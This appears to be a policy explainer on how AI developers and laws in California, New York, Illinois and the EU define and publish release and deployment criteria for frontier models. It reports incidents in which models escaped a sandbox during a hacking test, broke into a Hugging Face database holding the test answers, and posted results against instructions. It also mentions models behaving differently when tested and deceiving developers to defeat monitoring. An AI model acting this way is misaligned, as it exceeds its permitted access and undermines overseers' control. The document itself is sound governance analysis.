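# Publishing Release and Deployment Criteria for Frontier AI Systems

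## What are release and deployment criteria, and who applies them?

Release and deployment criteria are the conditions an AI developer sets for putting a model to use. They matter most for frontier models, general-purpose systems at or near the highest current level of capability, because these could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. Developers state their criteria in safety frameworks, which explain how a company assesses severe risks and what it requires before going ahead. The company that writes the criteria normally also applies them.

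A complete deployment criterion specifies a level of dangerous ability, a kind of use, and the safeguards that must be in place before that use begins. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, restricting access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere.

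OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties release and deployment criteria to two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The requirements at High differ by area, so a model's level alone doesn't determine whether OpenAI may release it. Once a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI may not offer it to outside users without safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, before staff use the model on a large scale. For self-improvement, OpenAI's area-specific guidelines list only stronger security at High. At Critical, in all three areas, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

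OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harm, by which it means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company deals with lesser harms under other policies.

### Internal use, limited release and general release

Deployment can be internal or external. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. External deployment, or release, makes the model available to some or all people or organisations outside the company. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, so a model faces at least two reviews before any customer can use it.

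A model can gain much more access when it moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the post by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company no longer connects the training environments of frontier models to the live internet. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Isolation then provides much less protection, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for problems such as leaks of sensitive data.

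Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 show that AI models can pose risks before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in one, models without their usual guardrails escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and also held the answers to the test. In the other, an unreleased model posted benchmark results publicly despite instructions to keep them private. The public did not have access to either version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

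A criterion that applies only at launch would not have covered either case. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a rule about internal deployment would have covered it only if the rule also governed testing. The same gap appeared again on 20 September, when a research model still in training got past OpenAI's network isolation through a configuration flaw, IT之家 reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

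Within external deployment, a limited release goes to chosen customers and a general release to anyone who signs up. OpenAI treats limiting access as a safeguard in itself, which it calls "trust-based access". To rely on it, OpenAI must show that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. Identity checks, established customer relationships, usage caps and gradually adding users while staff watch for abuse can all support that claim. A model that fails the condition for general release may therefore meet it for a limited one. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or releases its weights after launch, earlier assessments may no longer apply and the model may have to go through the process again.

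### Four things a developer can publish

A developer that promises to publish its criteria may mean the rule itself, the test evidence about a particular model, the reasons for a particular decision, or later changes to the rule. These often appear in different documents and at different times, and a developer can publish one without the others.

Developers usually publish test evidence in a system card, a public report on a model's tests and safeguards issued at launch. Outsiders also need the release rule to know what score would have stopped the launch, and they cannot check whether the developer followed that rule without the scores. Even with both, they may not be able to tell why the developer released the model, because the evidence seldom supports only one conclusion. Someone had to judge that the safeguards were good enough, and the developer's stated reasons are the only record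 of how that person reached the judgment.

Without a change log, readers can easily miss changes to a developer's criteria, because they would have to compare the old and new versions to find them. In the change log to the second version of its framework, OpenAI recorded that it had stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, and dropped the risk levels "low" and "medium". It gave a reason for each change.

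OpenAI's framework covers all four to some extent. For "major deployments", the company commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked area, its reasoning and any other decisive context. For models beyond the High threshold, it also commits to publishing information about safeguards. The framework does not define "major", and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

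### One decision, from first test to final approval

OpenAI's framework covers any frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers significant agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that only employees will use, if they substantially extend what such systems can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, decides unclear cases.

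OpenAI first tests the model indirectly. The High threshold in biology concerns whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Because OpenAI cannot give the model to novices and see whether they succeed, it uses automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, as proxies. For biology, these cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. For each scalable evaluation, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score that suggests the model may have reached the real capability threshold.

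A test score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. The company still treats any single result as a lower bound, since better techniques may appear after launch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that tests of whether a model behaves as intended are also limited, because no developer can put a model in every possible situation and a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

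Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or recommend a "deep dive" for more evidence. A deep dive may involve specialists who try to get harmful help from the model, laboratory studies, or assessment by an outside organisation. The indicative score serves mainly to make the group reach a judgement, and does not decide the outcome. If the model stays below the score, the group *may* conclude that no further action is necessary; if the model exceeds it, the group still weighs all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were.

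If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists each way severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguard that addresses it, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains with them in place (the residual risk). The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and also considers the risk that comparable models from other companies already pose. It can recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose an alternative, such as different access conditions.

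This process ends in the group's recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. It can reject the group's advice, though that advice may well carry great weight in practice. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in the framework's term, "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group.

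The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors, which sits above the chief executive, can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Release does not require the committee's approval, so the committee acts as a check on leadership only if it reviews a case in time. Outsiders have no vote, but they take part in testing when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available.

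### Is version 2 still the rule?

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is dated April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The causes were the Hugging Face breach and an assessment that Astra, a model then in preparation, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI had already dissolved the preparedness team that was responsible for the framework.

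In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, declared Astra the company's first model at that level and described the stronger safeguards this required. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, reported that the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before training runs could continue. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by late November 2026.

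OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but uses definitions and computing thresholds taken from law. When it issued this second document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is therefore the best public account of who decides what at OpenAI, but it is no longer complete. Readers have to combine it with several later posts to work out the current rule.

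### How developers came to publish frameworks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September of that year, and OpenAI followed with a trial version on 18 December. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises that version as limiting deployment or development according to a model's risk level. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with a published framework in December 2025, among them Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. On METR's count, at least eight of the twenty companies had therefore not kept their promise by then. METR found conditions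 for halting a planned deployment in only nine of the twelve frameworks. California and the European Union have since made some of this a legal duty.

### The dispute over publication

People outside the companies want rules they can hold developers to, and the incidents of 2026 have strengthened their case. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Public commitments also let critics compare what a developer does with what it promised. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. When the company signed agreements with four assessors in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat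 Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of that pledge.

However, a team that must score below a known threshold to launch has a reason to lower the score, whether or not the model becomes safer. A fixed rule can also limit the use of expert judgement. Experts may distrust a reassuring result, or have good grounds to think an alarming one spurious, but a developer that has bound itself to the number cannot easily act on either view. OpenAI left itself room for such cases by deciding on the totality of the evidence and warning readers not to treat its examples of safeguards as a definitive checklist. But the more discretion a developer keeps, the more room it has to make convenient exceptions, which outsiders cannot easily tell from sound judgement.

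## What does the law require developers to publish?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on what frontier developers must disclose. Each state law requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that breaks its own release rule can also break the law. None of the state laws sets a test that a model must pass before release. The EU relies more on disclosure to a regulator, and the public mostly gets summaries.

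### California: who and what the law covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers. The text doesn't explicitly limit the law to developers based in California, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out.

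The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are much lower than the ones OpenAI sets for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework.

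### The published framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects. Those closest to a release decision are how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model may have crossed one, and how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover:

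- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the response to safety incidents
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting around human oversight
- internal governance, the use of recognised standards, and the way the company updates the framework

The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. SB 53 does not specify a threshold, a test or an acceptable level of residual risk, and no official has to approve the framework before a launch.

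### What must appear before a launch

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may include all of this in a system card.

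The public therefore gets the rule and a summary of the evidence, but SB 53 does not separately require a developer to explain why it judged the model safe enough to release.

Under the statute, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Releasing a model to a few customers therefore requires a transparency report, but using it internally does not. A large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

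Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt too. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A model could therefore escape from a sandbox without the developer having to report it.

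### Changing the rule

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The statute doesn't require a developer to wait before acting on a change to its framework. On a plain reading, a developer could loosen a release condition on Monday, launch a model under the looser condition on Tuesday, and publish the new framework four weeks later. The transparency report would still be due on Tuesday and would have to summarise the steps the developer took to follow its framework, so a reader might notice the change sooner. The statute doesn't define "material". It also lets each developer explain in its own framework how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

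### Redaction and false statements

SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves it for a later investigation. No official reviews redactions in advance, and the law doesn't require developers to send the state an unredacted framework.

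The law also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

### The penalty for breaking one's own rule

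Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The provision names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. For a company just above the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The text is unclear on whether a long-running failure counts as one violation or many.

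Outsiders often cannot see whether a company has followed its framework, so the law also bars employers from retaliating against staff who report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

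### New York: more detail and a supervising office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have put a release criterion in the statute itself by banning the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiators dropped that clause.

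The remaining text of New York's law closely follows California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same grounds for redaction. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives the state a better argument against a vague framework, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

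New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with this office. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether a model is safe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

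The office's power to make rules may matter more. It can consider additional publication requirements and ask developers for their frameworks, so New York could ask for more without passing a new law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

### Illinois: an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its maximum penalties match New York's. But the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028.

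Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor that has employed or contracted specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

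The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the audit also covers whether it did. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with a weak release rule could receive a clean report for following it.

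Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state's emergency-management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. Ordinarily, the auditor may be the only outsider who compares the full text with what the company did.

### The European Union: more for the regulator than for the public

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can then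 request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

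The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a signatory to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which must include more about the release decision than any American state requires. The signatory must describe and justify its criteria for accepting a systemic risk, including its risk tiers, and outline the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate, with reasons, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Finally, the framework must state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to proceed.

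Signatories then have to apply these criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Code makes decisions on whether to proceed with development, release and use depend on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, signatories add safeguards and assess the risks again. Signatories still write the criteria, but they have to justify them to a regulator.

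That regulator is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signatories notify it of their full Framework and report to it on each model's risk assessment and safeguards. Every update to the Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that gives the reasons for the changes. The AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

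Signatories to the Code need to publish only summaries of their Framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. For example, OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as its public summary. The document describes risk tiers and safeguards but gives no forecast of when OpenAI will reach the next tier, although the Code requires one in the full Framework.

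### The four regimes compared

| Law | Main duties | Who sees what | Redaction | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (since 1 January 2026) | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report by launch; justify material changes within 30 days | Public: framework and transparency report. State only: internal-use summaries and incident reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law; describe the redaction and keep the full text for five years | Up to $1 million per violation |
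| **New York RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | As California, but "in detail"; file a disclosure statement | As California; the supervising office may add requirements | As California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| **Illinois SB 315** (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As California, plus an annual independent audit | As California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report; the auditor sees unredacted documents | As California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
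| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** (enforcement since 2 August 2026) | Adopt a Framework with justified criteria for accepting risk; assess and report on each model | AI Office: full Framework and model reports. Public: summaries where necessary | Public summaries may omit details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Requests for information, access or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

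### Two sets of documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by writing a new compliance document and keeping their existing safety policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic described it as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulation. Anthropic said the older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* page makes the same distinction.

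OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework continues as the company's own policy. OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible under SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible under the EU Code.

In California, the legally binding documents are Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. If either company departs from its document, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework are voluntary. In the EU, the binding text is the AI Act, and OpenAI's document is only a public description of how the company intends to comply.

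This division affects how far outsiders can rely on a release criterion. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI can now be penalized in California for breaking that commitment, although it decides what level of risk is acceptable. The detailed review procedure in the previous section comes from the voluntary document.

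Voluntary policies can also cover more than binding ones. OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies to models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases" where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework extends to significant agents that only employees will use. The compliance document is broader on harmful manipulation, however, because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its voluntary policy.

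Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. The argument holds for commitments in a compliance framework, because a developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. The developer can still make the change, and the 30-day rule does not obviously apply to a separate voluntary policy.

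The law still applies in part to the voluntary policies. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have followed the Responsible Scaling Policy could violate it. OpenAI's compliance document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment, and a prosecutor might argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the binding framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. That definition would support the prosecutor's argument, so a company's own label may not determine whether a document is binding.

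### Auditors, the White House accord and federal law

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on the people who check developers' claims, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate and regulate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to evaluate AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. AB 1405 requires the same agency to create a register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess.

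At the federal level, the newest commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No one can enforce the accord in court, so it adds no penalties to those in the state laws.

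The Trump administration has also tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force to bring such cases. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. The administration's National Policy Framework for AI also calls for federal law to override state laws, including those that regulate AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state duties remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

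Federal legislation could keep much of the California model. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, closely follows the state laws on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would raise the maximum penalty to $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, has a similar penalty and would go further than Illinois on audits. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a very large developer would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines this assessment as a review of the framework's adequacy, so a developer with a weak release rule could fail even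 if it had followed the rule exactly.

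## How specific are the published criteria?

The American state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks but let them decide how precise their release criteria should be. Most developers have kept theirs vague. Of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, only xAI made release depend on fixed limits for test results, and it dropped those limits in June 2026. All three now judge for themselves whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

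### What the frameworks have in common

In March 2025, METR checked twelve developers' frameworks for nine common elements. All twelve described how the developer would update the framework. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and eleven covered safeguards for deployed models. Nine set capability thresholds. Eight set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development.

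xAI was one of the four developers without conditions for halting a deployment, even though METR singled out xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on numerical benchmarks. xAI's draft at the time described thresholds and metrics that "could be used" to manage safety. A developer can therefore publish a number without committing to do anything when a model misses it.

METR also noted that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. OpenAI's and xAI's current frameworks both use that phrase in their conditions for release.

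### xAI: from numbers to judgement

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, set two numerical limits, which the company called its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". One used an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The other limit used MASK, a public test that compares a model's response to a neutral question with its response under pressure to lie. The model's dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2.

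xAI set no number for cybersecurity. Outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks, so it relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. It promised to look at the risk again for future releases.

In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still reported tests under the 2025 framework. The next version of the framework, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains neither numerical limit. xAI must now determine that a model's risks are acceptable before it goes ahead, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The document does not explain why xAI dropped the limits.

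xAI also wrote that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the framework doesn't set out any tiers. That sentence and the one before it match OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month earlier, word for word. OpenAI's document does contain tiers.

### OpenAI: tiers described in words

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers of ability in each of three areas: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 for biology if it gives people with only basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full process of making a biological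 threat without human intervention.

In cybersecurity, a Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the framework gives no test scores for them. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing beforehand.

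As under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI bases its finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so test scores inform the finding but do not settle it. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so with Astra in August 2026, after internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

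The Frontier Governance Framework does not assign particular safeguards to each tier, so even a clear finding about a system's tier does not determine the release decision.

### Anthropic: an argued case

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It lists four capability thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
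- the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- the ability of a widely trusted AI system to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automation of research in key fields, starting with AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plan from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. At the first threshold, the argument must show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, the company no longer commits to following its full recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

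Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is more concrete. It will keep or improve its current protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) at least as robust as its original ones. It will limit exemptions to trusted users and keep looking for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). For more capable models, Anthropic now finds lists of required controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue.

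Anthropic makes its own argument in a risk report every three to six months. The company must assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If the argument depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

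### One invented model under four texts

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the general public after these results:

- With its safeguards on, the model answers 3 of 100 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- Its dishonesty rate on MASK is 40%.
- With its refusals removed, it helps novices complete far more steps of a laboratory exercise than they could with the tools of 2021.
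- It breaks into a reasonably well-defended test network in 6 of 10 attempts, without human help.
- It finds one unknown flaw in a well-defended system, but an expert has to turn the flaw into a working attack.
- Testers need 30 hours to find a way past the biology safeguards, and the developer then blocks it.

The table shows what an outsider could work out from each text.

| Text | Biology | Cybersecurity | Can an outsider predict the release decision? |
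|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | Passes: 3% is below 5% | No limit | Only that biology and honesty would not block release |
| xAI, June 2026 | No stated threshold | No stated threshold | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Probably Tier 2 | At least Tier 2; Tier 3 uncertain | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Probably crosses the first threshold | No threshold in the policy | No, but some of the safeguards are predictable |

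xAI's old limits give the only definite answers. The model passes on biology and, at 40%, on honesty. Had it answered 6 of the 100 restricted questions, it would have failed, however little it could help an attacker. The limit concerned only how often a model answered, so xAI would have applied the same rule to a weak model and a very capable one.

Even the passing result is uncertain. If the 100 questions are a random sample of what users might ask, a 95% confidence interval for the true answer rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes values well above the limit. The framework did not specify how many questions to ask or what margin to allow for sampling error.

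In cybersecurity, the old xAI text is not specific enough where it matters most. xAI relied on basic refusals because its models were weaker than human professionals, and the hypothetical model's results cast doubt on that reason. xAI promised to reassess but did not commit to any particular result. Under the June version, an outsider can predict only that xAI will run an evaluation and must call the risk acceptable before a public release.

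The OpenAI text makes the model easier to classify. The laboratory result closely fits Tier 2 in biology, and the attacks on the test network fit Tier 2 in cybersecurity. Tier 3 is harder to judge. Its description refers to "many" systems and no human intervention, while the model needed help with its one new flaw. But OpenAI might decide, as it did with Astra, that it cannot rule out Tier 3. An outsider also cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept safeguards that experts took 30 hours to defeat.

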